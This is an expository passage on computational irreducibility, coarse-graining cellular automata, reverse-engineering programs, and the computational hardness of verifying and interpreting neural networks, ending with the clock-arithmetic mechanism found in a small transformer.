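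These proofs show that very simple systems can be universal, which surprised many people. They don't show that almost all complex-looking systems are universal, which Coleman, in a student project on cellular automata, describes as Wolfram's conjecture. The conjecture would be hard to prove because nobody has defined "obviously simple" precisely enough. The words "almost all" are essential because, in the 1950s, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed problems that no algorithm can solve but that are still easier than predicting a universal machine.

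Universality guarantees that some starting states lead to computations as hard as any other, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts in particular cases. A laptop is universal, yet if it is printing the even numbers in order from 2, anyone can predict that the thousandth will be 2,000.

The time hierarchy theorem shows that some computations need a lot of time. The proof defines a problem that no fast program can solve. The task is to take the text of a program, *n* symbols long, determine what the program answers within *n*² steps when given its own text as input, and give the opposite answer. A program that always solved this within *n*² steps would have to give the opposite of its own answer when run on its own text. The problem can be solved with slightly more time by running the program and reversing its answer. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*,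 use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine on every program by more than a small factor, because that would also speed up programs that the theorem shows can't be sped up. But the theorem's hard problems are constructed for the proof, and the theorem doesn't apply to rule 30 started from one black cell.

In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods came closer to a natural example by proving that predicting rule 110 for *t* steps is P-complete. Any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time can therefore be efficiently rewritten as a question about what rule 110 will do. Many processors can share the work of predicting rule 90, because each starting cell contributes separately to the answer. If they could speed up predicting rule 110 as drastically, they could do the same for every polynomial-time problem. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, though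 nobody has proved it. The result doesn't rule out smaller savings, such as needing only *t* updates instead of *t*².

### Making the definition exact

"Less work than running it" is hard to define precisely. For any single question about rule 30, the fastest program already contains the answer and prints it, so a useful definition has to concern one program that works for every *n*. The amount of work also depends on the type of machine. To check whether a word of *n* letters reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape needs around *n*² steps, but one with two tapes needs only around *n*. And since larger machines can speed up any computation by a constant factor, only the rate at which the work grows can matter.

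In Wolfram's own formulation, the only way to reach step *n* is to go through all the earlier steps. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that this formulation is not robust. Someone could run rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout and swap them back at the end. They would never write down the original intermediate rows, but we wouldn't call this a shortcut.

Zwirn and Delahaye allow for such disguises. Let *M* be the fastest program that produces every row in turn up to row *n*, and let *T*(*n*) be the time it takes. Another program counts as an approximation of *M* if it produces data *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> and so on in order, and a single fixed procedure can convert each *r<sub>i</sub>* into row *i* in *F*(*i*) steps. The conversion has to be cheap, so they require that

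*F*(*n*) = o(*T*(*n*) / *n*),

which means that for large *n* the conversion takes a negligible fraction of the average time *M* spends on a row. An automaton is irreducible if every program that finds row *n* for all *n* is an approximation of *M*.

They prove from this that no program can find row *n* of an irreducible automaton substantially faster than *M*. Suppose one could. By definition it would be an approximation, so we could pause it at each *r<sub>i</sub>*, convert *r<sub>i</sub>* into row *i*, and continue. The conversions would add almost nothing to the running time, so we would have a program that produced every row faster than *M*. This is impossible because *M* is the fastest such program.

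Zwirn and Delahaye leave open the problem of proving that any specific system fits the definition. The candidates they suggest include rules 30 and 110, the powers of 2 in decimal notation, and the *n*th prime number. At least two of these look like poor candidates. To find 2<sup>1000</sup>, one can start with 2 and follow the binary digits of 1,000, squaring at each digit after the first and also doubling if the digit is 1. This takes 14 multiplications, while listing every power up to 2<sup>1000</sup> means writing about 150,000 digits. With fast methods of multiplication, the advantage grows without limit as the exponent increases. Mathematicians can also find the *n*th prime without listing all the earlier ones. Such shortcuts can go undiscovered for a long time, so the fact that nobody has found one for rule 30 is only moderate evidence that none exists.

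The candidate 2<sup>*n*</sup> also shows why notation matters. In binary it is a 1 followed by *n* zeros, so it needs no calculation. Zwirn's follow-up, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), mentions a finding by Reisinger and colleagues that irreducibility seems to depend on how a problem is represented. An interpreter who fails to find a shortcut may therefore be using the wrong encoding.

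### Leaving out the details

Even if a system is irreducible, an interpreter might not care about every detail. Sailors want to know tomorrow's wind and don't need to know how each molecule of air will move. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether ignoring details could make cellular automata predictable.

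They coarse-grained the automata, which means that they grouped detailed states into fewer, larger ones and described only how those change. Take blocks of *N* neighbouring cells, and let a table *P* replace each possible block with a single coarse symbol. Look at the automaton only once every *N* steps. The coarse-graining works if there is a rule *g* for the coarse cells such that

*P*(*f*<sup>*N*</sup>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>)) = *g*(*P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *P*(*x*<sub>2</sub>), *P*(*x*<sub>3</sub>))

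for any three adjacent blocks *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>. On the left, we run the original rule *f* for *N* steps, which determines the new middle block, and then translate that block. On the right, we translate first and run the coarse rule once. The two must always agree exactly, and *P* may not give every block the same symbol. This is close to Wolpert and Korbel's condition for a mapping, except that here the mapping deliberately discards information.

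Rule 146 is an example. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The coarse rule for these blocks is rule 128, under which a cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

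This works because, under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can only come from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, and so from nine adjacent black cells three steps earlier. A solid black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end at every step. A stretch of 2,001 black cells will shrink to a single cell after exactly 1,000 steps, whatever surrounds it. The interpreter can predict this immediately, but would have to run the rule to find out what the surroundings will look like. Changing a few of the surrounding cells can permanently alter the detailed pattern without altering the coarse one.

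Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including many with complex behaviour. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them with left and right or black and white swapped. They didn't know whether these rules can't be coarse-grained or whether they had run out of computing power. The number of ways to translate each block into one of two symbols grows from about 65,000 for blocks of four cells to 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> for blocks of seven.

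*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) presents a way to avoid most of this search. The program fills in the table *P* one block at a time, works out which other entries each choice forces, and backtracks at the first contradiction. On an ordinary laptop, it checked every possible coarse-graining of one elementary rule by another for blocks of up to seven cells. It found 56 new ones, all with blocks of five or six cells. It still found none for the same 16 rules, and whether they can be coarse-grained is an open question.

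Some of the 240 successes are very modest. In rule 110, the block 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If we translate that block as 1 and every other block of five as 0, the coarse automaton is all 0 from its first step onwards. This is a correct prediction about a universal system, but it only rules out the return of one pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the result trivial. They also describe rule 110 as the only elementary rule proved irreducible, but by a looser definition than Zwirn and Delahaye's. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, treats irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability. A system is undecidable in this sense if no algorithm can answer certain questions about its indefinite future, such as whether a given starting row will ever settle down.

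Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed a universal automaton with 14 colours but left some entries in its rule unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its colour, then found a coarse version with four colours in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version shows where three kinds of lasting structure are and leaves out all the activity around them.

Israeli and Goldenfeld were surprised by how often coarse-graining worked. With blocks of two cells, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules to two colours. A block of two cells has four possible colours, and a random four-colour rule allows such a coarse-graining only about once in 16 million attempts. They suggest the difference arises because the rule table for large blocks is enormous but contains no more information than the original eight entries, and this regularity makes a coarse-graining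 more likely. In their numerical experiments, simpler tables were easier to coarse-grain. They expect nearly all automata to have some coarse-graining at a large enough scale, but they didn't prove this, and many of these coarse-grainings could be as trivial as the one for rule 110.

They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity, because an irreducible system may still behave simply at large scales. That conclusion is fair for rule 146 if the rule is irreducible, which nobody has proved. We don't yet have a useful coarse version of rule 30.

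### Pockets of reducibility and concepts

Wolfram agrees that irreducible systems have predictable aspects, which he calls pockets of reducibility. In his essay on bigger brains, he says every irreducible system must contain infinitely many of them. He thinks science consists largely of finding these pockets and that brains depend on them. An animal can't simulate every detail of its surroundings before deciding where to go, so it has to use features that let it predict what will happen with less computation.

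Wolfram also connects these pockets of reducibility with concepts. A concept such as "rock" groups together countless images and arrangements of matter, and it is useful because we can say things about rocks in general without checking each one. People can group concepts into broader ones, such as lions and tigers into big cats. He estimates that each human language has about 30,000 common words, and in his rough picture each word corresponds to a concept and each concept to a pocket. He argues that because the world as a whole is irreducible, no fixed set of concepts can describe everything, and we will eventually meet things we have no concepts for. He suspects that larger brains could use more pockets at once.

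One example is Rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic. Black cells are cars, white cells are empty road, and a car moves one place to the right if that place is free. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it with blocks of two cells, using one symbol for no cars, one for a single car and one for two. Here the coarse symbols match words that drivers already use, since the first marks empty road, the second mostly marks freely flowing traffic, and the third marks jams.

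Most pockets are probably much less useful than this. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked at longer and longer blocks in rule 110 and kept finding new patterns that can't appear after the first few steps and that contain no shorter pattern of this kind. If this continues, there are infinitely many such patterns, and each gives another true prediction. The patterns have some practical use, since someone simulating rule 110 in blocks of 21 cells can ignore about 97% of the entries in the block table after the first 21 steps. But hardly anyone would want a word for each pattern. Even if Wolfram is right that there are always more pockets, an irreducible system may not have one that answers the interpreter's question.

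The interpreter has some choice about which pocket to use. Rule 146, for example, has both the two-colour description in which solid stretches shrink and a 62-colour description of blocks of six cells that loses very little detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which coarse descriptions are valid, and observers choose among them according to their interests. This supports the modest claim that interpreters need their own goals to select what to explain, but it doesn't make the explanation arbitrary.

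### What the limit blocks

Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that if the process leading from neurons to consciousness is irreducible, we may have no way to "understand" consciousness, because they take understanding something to mean predicting, or at least anticipating, how it will turn out. But prediction is only one of the five achievements in the metal box example, not the whole of understanding.

Irreducibility limits prediction. If rule 30 is irreducible, an interpreter can still find row *n* by running the rule, and a faster computer can do this sooner, but for large *n* nobody can avoid that computation.

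The limit doesn't prevent anyone from describing the mechanism. The table near the start of this section gives the complete mechanism of rule 30 and is simple enough to apply by hand. It also passes Freeborn's test of compression, since eight binary digits and the words "one black cell" are enough to generate the million cells of the first thousand rows. That test measures the length of a description, not the time needed to work out its consequences, so a short and complete explanation can still be slow to use.

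Understanding each part of a computation is also not always enough to predict what the whole will do. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) arranged three rules in a repeating order along a row of cells, so that neighbouring cells follow different rules. Each rule alone produces only trivial behaviour, but together they emulate rule 110, and more than 90% of random starting rows settle into this emulation.

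An irreducible system can also be mapped to familiar concepts, but if the mapping is easy to apply in both directions and the concepts allow quick prediction, they must leave out some detail. If they preserved every detail, we could translate the starting state into concepts, quickly work out how the concepts will change, and translate the result back. That would be a shortcut, which an irreducible system does not have.

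People can also know what an irreducible process is for. For example, they use Rule 30 to generate random numbers, and it suits that purpose because its output is hard to predict.

The effects of an intervention can be only partly predicted without running the computation. If someone changes one cell of rule 30, the cell to its right will always differ at the next step, because changing a cell's left-hand neighbour always changes the result. The right-hand edge of the disturbance therefore moves exactly one cell per step, forever. Finding out what happens behind that edge generally requires running the rule twice, with and without the change, and comparing the rows.

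Sharing a system's goals wouldn't remove the limit on prediction. If two people both want to know the colour of the billionth cell in rule 30's centre column, sharing that goal doesn't help either of them find it. Knowing a system's goal can make it easier to predict, as with Dennett's chess computer, but this helps a player who wants the computer to lose just as much as one who wants it to win.

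Shared goals might help an interpreter notice a useful coarse description sooner, as people who drive to work soon learn to think in terms of traffic jams. But whether such a description exists depends on the system's rules. An exact copy of an irreducible system would share all its goals and still need just as many steps to reach the result.

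## Reverse-engineering an opaque program

Nobody knows a quick way to predict rule 30, even though its whole mechanism fits on one line. The programs that engineers inherit from former colleagues, by contrast, usually finish in a fraction of a second but contain thousands of instructions that nobody can follow.

### From steps to purposes

Suppose an engineer finds an undocumented program on a warehouse computer. It takes a twelve-digit number and returns a single digit. There are a trillion possible inputs, so she can't list them all as the person with the metal box could. She tries a few and finds that 978030640615 gives 7. If she raises the third digit by one, the answer drops by one, to 6. If she raises the twelfth digit by one instead, the answer drops by three, to 4.

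Next she runs the program one instruction at a time and records its memory. Twelve neighbouring cells each hold a number from 0 to 9, so she guesses that they are a list of the input digits. Another cell alternates between 1 and 3, and she names it "weight". One more cell goes through the values 9, 30, 38, 38, 41, 41, 47, 59, 59, 77, 78 and 93, and she names it "total". She chooses these names because the program seems to multiply each digit by the weight and add the result to the total. The answer, 7, is the amount needed to bring 93 up to the next multiple of ten.

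These names are a mapping, and she can test it. She stops the program after the seventh digit, changes the total from 47 to 48, and predicts that the answer will now be 6. She also tries numbers she hasn't used before.

If all this works, she can explain every step, but the 3 still looks arbitrary. Then she notices the same twelve digits on the back of a book, followed by a 7. The program calculates the last digit of a barcode, which lets a shop's computer detect typing errors. One wrong digit changes the total by the size of the error or three times that, and neither can be a multiple of ten. If the weight were 2, typing 6 instead of 1 could change the total by ten, and the computer would miss the error. The purpose explains why the weight is 3, and she can understand this without caring whether the shop charges the right price.

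Programmers usually write in a language with readable names, which a compiler normally discards when it translates the program into machine code. A decompiler tries to reverse the translation. Wolfram, in *Decompilers*, describes this as inferring higher-level purposes from lower-level steps, and says it is normally reliable only if the machine code is a fairly direct translation. But compilers often rearrange a program to make it faster. For example, a program might divide 93 by ten to find its last digit. Since division is slow, many compilers instead multiply by 3,435,973,837 and drop the last 35 binary digits, which gives the same quotient, 9. An analyst who doesn't know this trick will find an enormous constant with no obvious connection to ten.

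A program is harder to understand when the analyst has its data but not the rules for running it. Wolfram, in a note on meaning in programs, points out that a system will do something under any rules the analyst tries, so the analyst needs a criterion for which behaviour is meaningful. He compares the search to codebreaking, where the criterion is readable English. In most traditional computer languages, the analyst may be able to spot a wrong guess because programs chosen at random usually crash. Cellular automata don't crash, and random rules very often produce behaviour that looks interesting.

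### When the analyst lacks the idea

The engineer already knew about lists, totals and remainders. AI researchers have discussed a puzzle that removes this advantage. An explorer finds a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. They can watch its memory change, but it has no usable screen or keyboard, and its program organises data in a way that no human has thought of. How should the explorer try to understand the program?

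A program that uses a hash table would be hard to reverse-engineer for someone who has never heard of one. A hash table stores each item in a place calculated from the item itself. A very simple one might add up the alphabetical positions of a word's letters and use the last digit of the sum as the word's place. DOG gives 4 + 15 + 7 = 26, so it goes in place 6. COW gives 41 and goes in place 1. CAT gives 24 and goes in place 4. ACT also gives 24, but place 4 is taken, so it goes in the next free place, 5. To find out whether the table contains DOG, the program calculates 6 and looks there, which is much faster than searching through every word.

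In memory, the hash table looks like a jumble with gaps. Some programs also mix in a new random number each time they start, so the same words will be in different places on the next run. Someone could record the memory for years and train a neural network to predict its next state without ever getting the idea of a hash table. Without that idea, they couldn't build one from scratch, adapt it to a new problem or explain it to a friend.

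One suggestion is to spend less time looking at the memory and more time programming. Someone who has to do a slow calculation for each item on a long list with many repeats will want a quick way to check whether an item has come up before. They may invent the hash table to do this, and then recognise it in the alien computer.

This is the best case so far for sharing goals. The explorer takes on the kind of problem that the alien programmers had, and gets the missing concept as a by-product. But the explorer only has to share the problem, not the reason for solving it. The aliens may have used the table to keep track of their enemies, while the explorer uses it for library books. Sharing the problem isn't necessary either, because a colleague who knew about hash tables could explain them.

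The suggestion also assumes that people and aliens tend to find the same solutions. In a 2026 Q&A, Wolfram describes experiments in which he evolved small programs towards a given objective. Different runs sometimes converged on the same structure, but problems rarely had only one solution. The explorer also has to do the programming themselves, because a neural network trained to do the work might come to use something like a hash table without anyone noticing.

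### A processor with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out this exercise on a real device that people already understood, the MOS 6502. This was the processor in the Apple I computer, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical one. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip exactly and record every transistor. They then analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods to see whether these would reveal the design that engineering students learn: registers that hold numbers, an arithmetic unit that contains adders, and a decoder that interprets instructions.

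Three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, took the place of animal behaviours. The simulator was slow and had no joystick, so nobody played the games, and each ran for ten simulated seconds as it started up.

First they damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture. For 1,560 transistors, none of the games could. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These published figures add up to 3,511, one too many.) Transistors perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, and none is specific to a game. But if the chip were a brain, someone might conclude from the 186 that it had *Donkey Kong* transistors. Finding that a transistor matters for only one of the three games reveals little about its role, and the result is unlikely to carry over to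 a fourth game.

The other methods also found patterns:

| Method | What neuroscientists use it to find | Result on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering by connections | Types of cell | Several types, although the chip has only one physical kind of transistor |
| Tuning curves | Cells that respond to a feature of a stimulus | Transistors that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel, though they weren't directly related to it |
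| Regional activity | Rhythms in parts of the brain | Brain-like rhythms that were by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | Regions whose past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Dimensionality reduction | A few patterns that summarise all the activity | Six patterns, including some that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing |

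Some of these findings are true, and the last row even identifies meaningful signals. But Jonas and Kording could recognise them only by comparing the patterns with a list of 25 known signals. A repairer couldn't use any of the results to work out what a dead transistor used to do.

More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because there was nothing left to record. Jonas and Kording blame the experiments, the theory and the analysis. Starting a game uses many functions at once, so damage to one of them is hard to interpret. They could have learned more if the chip had only done addition, because a fault that made sums 8 too small whenever the three right-hand columns produced a carry would have been easy to identify. They also note that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. Knowing what the games were for didn't give them this idea, and it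 made the misleading conclusion about *Donkey Kong* more tempting.

The study shows that an interpreter can have a complete description of a system and the freedom to change anything in it, and still fail for lack of a good hypothesis. It doesn't show that brains or chips are beyond understanding, because it tests simple uses of particular methods, and a brain differs from a processor in many ways. Jonas and Kording think neuroscientists could understand the chip if they approached it differently.

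### A proof that nobody can explain

A mathematical proof should be easier to understand than a chip, because its purpose is known and each step comes with a justification. Wolfram has an example where this wasn't enough. It concerns the logical operation NAND, written here as ∘, where *a* ∘ *b* is false if *a* and *b* are both true, and true otherwise. NAND satisfies the rule

((*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ *c*) ∘ (*a* ∘ ((*a* ∘ *c*) ∘ *a*)) = *c*.

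Anyone can check this by trying the eight combinations of true and false. It is much harder to show that all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, follows from this one rule. Even *a* ∘ *b* = *b* ∘ *a* needs a long derivation. In 2000, Wolfram had a computer search for a proof, and it found one with about 100 steps. Each step replaces an expression with one that an earlier line has shown to be equal, so a patient reader can check them all. But Wolfram said in 2026 that the proof was still "completely incomprehensible", although he and others had tried for years to understand it.

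He says a proof can be used to guarantee that a result is true or to explain why it is true. A reliable computation can also provide the guarantee. When his company released the software Mathematica in 1988, some users asked for proofs of its answers, but he says that within about a year they accepted that a precise computation was enough. The NAND proof hardly explains why its result is true.

The proof may have an explanation that nobody has found yet. Wolfram observes that most results of this kind have many possible proofs, and one of the others might be easier to follow. Or every proof may be long and have no useful summary, as with an irreducible computation. In either case, readers know exactly which equation the proof is meant to reach and want to reach it too, so their trouble doesn't come from failing to know or share the goal.

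### Limits on methods for all programs

In 1953, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no tool can correctly report what every program does. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as adding two numbers, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we had a tool that could always tell whether a program adds its two inputs, and we wanted to know whether some program *P* ever stops. We could write a new program that first runs *P* and then adds its two inputs. The new program adds if and only if *P* stops, so we could use the tool to find out whether *P* stops. Since *P* could be any program, this contradicts Turing's result.

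Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program, so someone can still prove that a particular program adds. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as its length, or to a class of devices that always stop and have finitely many inputs. An interpreter can settle whether the metal box adds by trying all 65,536 settings. A neural network with a fixed number of layers also always stops, and it has finitely many possible inputs if they have a fixed number of digits. Someone could therefore answer any question about its outputs in principle, though perhaps not within the lifetime of the universe.

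Other results are about obfuscators, which deliberately scramble a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to read. Ideally, the scrambled code would be no more useful than a sealed box that runs it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They constructed programs that reveal a secret only if their input is code that behaves the same way they do. Anyone who has such a program's code, however scrambled, can learn the secret by running the program on its own code, but someone with only the sealed box has no code to give it.

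Cryptographers then turned to a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell which of them a scrambled program came from. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. If those assumptions hold, a programmer can hide which of two such methods a program uses. An analyst could run the scrambled program and might discover what it computes and why someone wanted it, but couldn't recover the original mechanism. The result applies to deliberate scrambling and doesn't show that ordinary training does anything similar to a neural network.

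### One input and all inputs

Most neural networks are easy to run. For example, a network that decides whether a 784-pixel picture shows a cat might have one layer of 300 units followed by a single output. One pass takes 784 × 300 + 300 = 235,500 multiplications for any picture, which a laptop can do in less than a millisecond. Irreducibility matters little for a single pass because hardly anyone needs a shortcut for something so quick.

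Making a claim about every picture is much harder, because there are about 10<sup>1888</sup> possible pictures if each pixel has 256 possible shades. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes verifying a network as checking whether any input in a specified set leads to an output in a specified unsafe set. For example, a user might check whether changing each pixel in a picture of a cat by at most a small amount could make the network answer "not a cat".

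The problem can be solved exactly for networks whose units replace negative sums with zero, since every unit either passes its sum on or outputs zero. If we fix which units do which, the rest of the calculation involves only multiplying and adding, and the problem becomes easy. But 300 units allow 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, such patterns. Verification programs can rule out many patterns at once, but in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A dangerous picture is easy to check once someone has found it, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that every exact method must sometimes take time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and particular networks may be much easier.

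Short explanations are hard to find too. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's units that is responsible for some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits in plain layered networks like the one above. In the paper, a circuit is sufficient if removing all the other units leaves the network's output unchanged.

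Suppose we want a sufficient circuit with at most 20 units for one particular picture. We can check a proposed circuit by running it once and comparing the outputs, but finding one is NP-complete. If the circuit has to work for every picture, even checking a proposal may be hard, because the circuit could fail on a single unusual picture. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding such a circuit is among the hardest problems in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, a class above NP that covers searches for something that passes a test on all inputs. They suggest that the difference between the two problems partly explains why researchers sometimes find circuits that look right on the examples they tested but fail on others.

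The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow, and under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. But some related questions are easy. We can find units that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another by running the network on the pictures and checking each unit's response. We can also easily find a sufficient circuit and one unit that it can't do without. If we remove the units in some order, the output is right at the start and wrong by the end, so at some point removing a single unit makes it wrong. By repeatedly halving the range, we can find such a point among a million units with about 20 tests. The circuit just before that point may still contain many useless units.

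An example from Hadad and colleagues shows why removing parts of a network one at a time can mislead. The network has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each 0 or 1, and six parts. The first part outputs *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the second and third each output *x*<sub>1</sub>. The fourth and fifth each output 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and the sixth always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1, and 0 otherwise. The second and third parts cancel out, as do the fourth and fifth, so the network's output always equals *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the first part alone would be enough. But someone who starts with all six parts can safely remove only the sixth and is left with five, because removing any other single part makes some outputs wrong. The second and fourth parts together would also be enough, so two researchers could find correct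 circuits with no parts in common.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that the circuit researchers find also depends on their choices about how to divide the network into parts, which parts to change, and how to measure whether the circuit matches.

The results on circuits concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes them easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it. Researchers can also settle for a guarantee that covers only some inputs. Hadad and colleagues use a verification program to check that a small vision network and a proposed circuit, given the same input, produce outputs within a chosen distance of each other throughout a region around some example pictures. They found that circuits chosen by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the picture, while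 their own circuits came with a guarantee for the whole region, though the method doesn't check pictures outside it.

### Grading an explanation by the proof it permits

If checking a claim about all inputs takes so much computation, an explanation that greatly reduces that computation must contain real information about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to measure understanding by how short a proof of the network's accuracy an explanation allows, and how high an accuracy the proof can guarantee.

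Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each network gives every input number a weight, called attention, and copies the numbers with the most attention to its output. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the inputs 5, 17, 39 and 40, the number 40 therefore gets about 77% of the attention, 39 gets nearly all the rest, and the network answers 40.

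A proof here is a calculation on the network's weights, plus a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. Whatever the explanation leaves out, the proof must assume to be as harmful as it could be. One can always prove without any work that the accuracy is at least zero. At the other extreme, one can run all 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

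| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation in more detail | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof saves work by checking only simpler inputs. For example, to show that the network is right about 10, 25, 40 and 30, it checks only inputs that also end in 30 and have 40 as their largest number, but contain at most one other value, such as 10, 10, 40 and 30. The third proof also uses the fact that small numbers get little attention. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

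Shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy because the explanation is not quite true and ignores small effects in the networks. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, which is some evidence that the method measures what it should.

This measure, unlike Freeborn's test of compression, counts the steps of the calculation, so an explanation scores well only if it also makes the consequences quick to find.

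Gross and colleagues' main obstacle was noise. To shorten a proof further, they replaced several of the network's tables of weights with simpler approximations, each with a small error. These errors stay small when the real network combines the tables, but without an explanation of why, they had to assume the worst possible combination. This made the estimated error orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that researchers might accept arguments about what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case. They also couldn't find a much shorter way to prove that the copying works, and the proofs gave them no really new insight into the networks.

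*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Earlier researchers had described the algorithm but not how one layer carried out its part. The paper explains that the layer in effect estimates the area under a curve by adding up narrow strips, and supports this with a formal proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that work on these networks and on related algebraic tasks also produced useful guarantees, and that more detailed explanations gave better ones. It proposes building proofs from crosscoders, separate networks trained to describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features. A general method for this could apply to any network that has a crosscoder.

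*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can grade a mechanical explanation whatever method produced it. But the person grading it has to specify what counts as a right answer from the network. Gross and colleagues knew their networks should pick the largest number because they had trained the networks to do so. Someone who found one of these networks without knowing what it was trained to do would have to guess its task before proving anything about its accuracy.

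## Testing a mapping inside a neural network

Perhaps the clearest known mapping between a neural network and human concepts is for a network that does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. For example, 9 + 5 is 2, because the hand passes 12 and starts again.

### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible addition problems. The network first replaces each number with a list of 128 values, called its embedding. Training sets these values, and nothing in the design indicates that 5 comes after 4. Attention then combines the two embeddings, a layer of 512 units processes the result, and the network scores each of the 113 possible answers.

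Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It stores each angle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, so it can't just add the angles directly. Instead it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and this result. The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side, scores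 −1.

With 113 hours on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to separate them reliably. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times between 0 and 113. An answer that is wrong by 8 lands right next to the right one on the first circle, where it scores 0.998, but nearly opposite it on the second. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

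The first clue was in the embeddings, where the 128 values rise and fall in waves as the number goes from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were present in significant amounts, and the later parts of the network used only five of those. At the other end of the network, the weights that turn the 512 units into scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

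They then checked what the units send to each pattern. For the cosine pattern of frequency 14, the largest terms were 44.6 cos *x* cos *y* and −43.6 sin *x* sin *y*. The identity predicts coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these nearly match. A multiple of cos(*x* + *y*) accounted for 93% of the variation in this case and 93 to 98% in the other nine.

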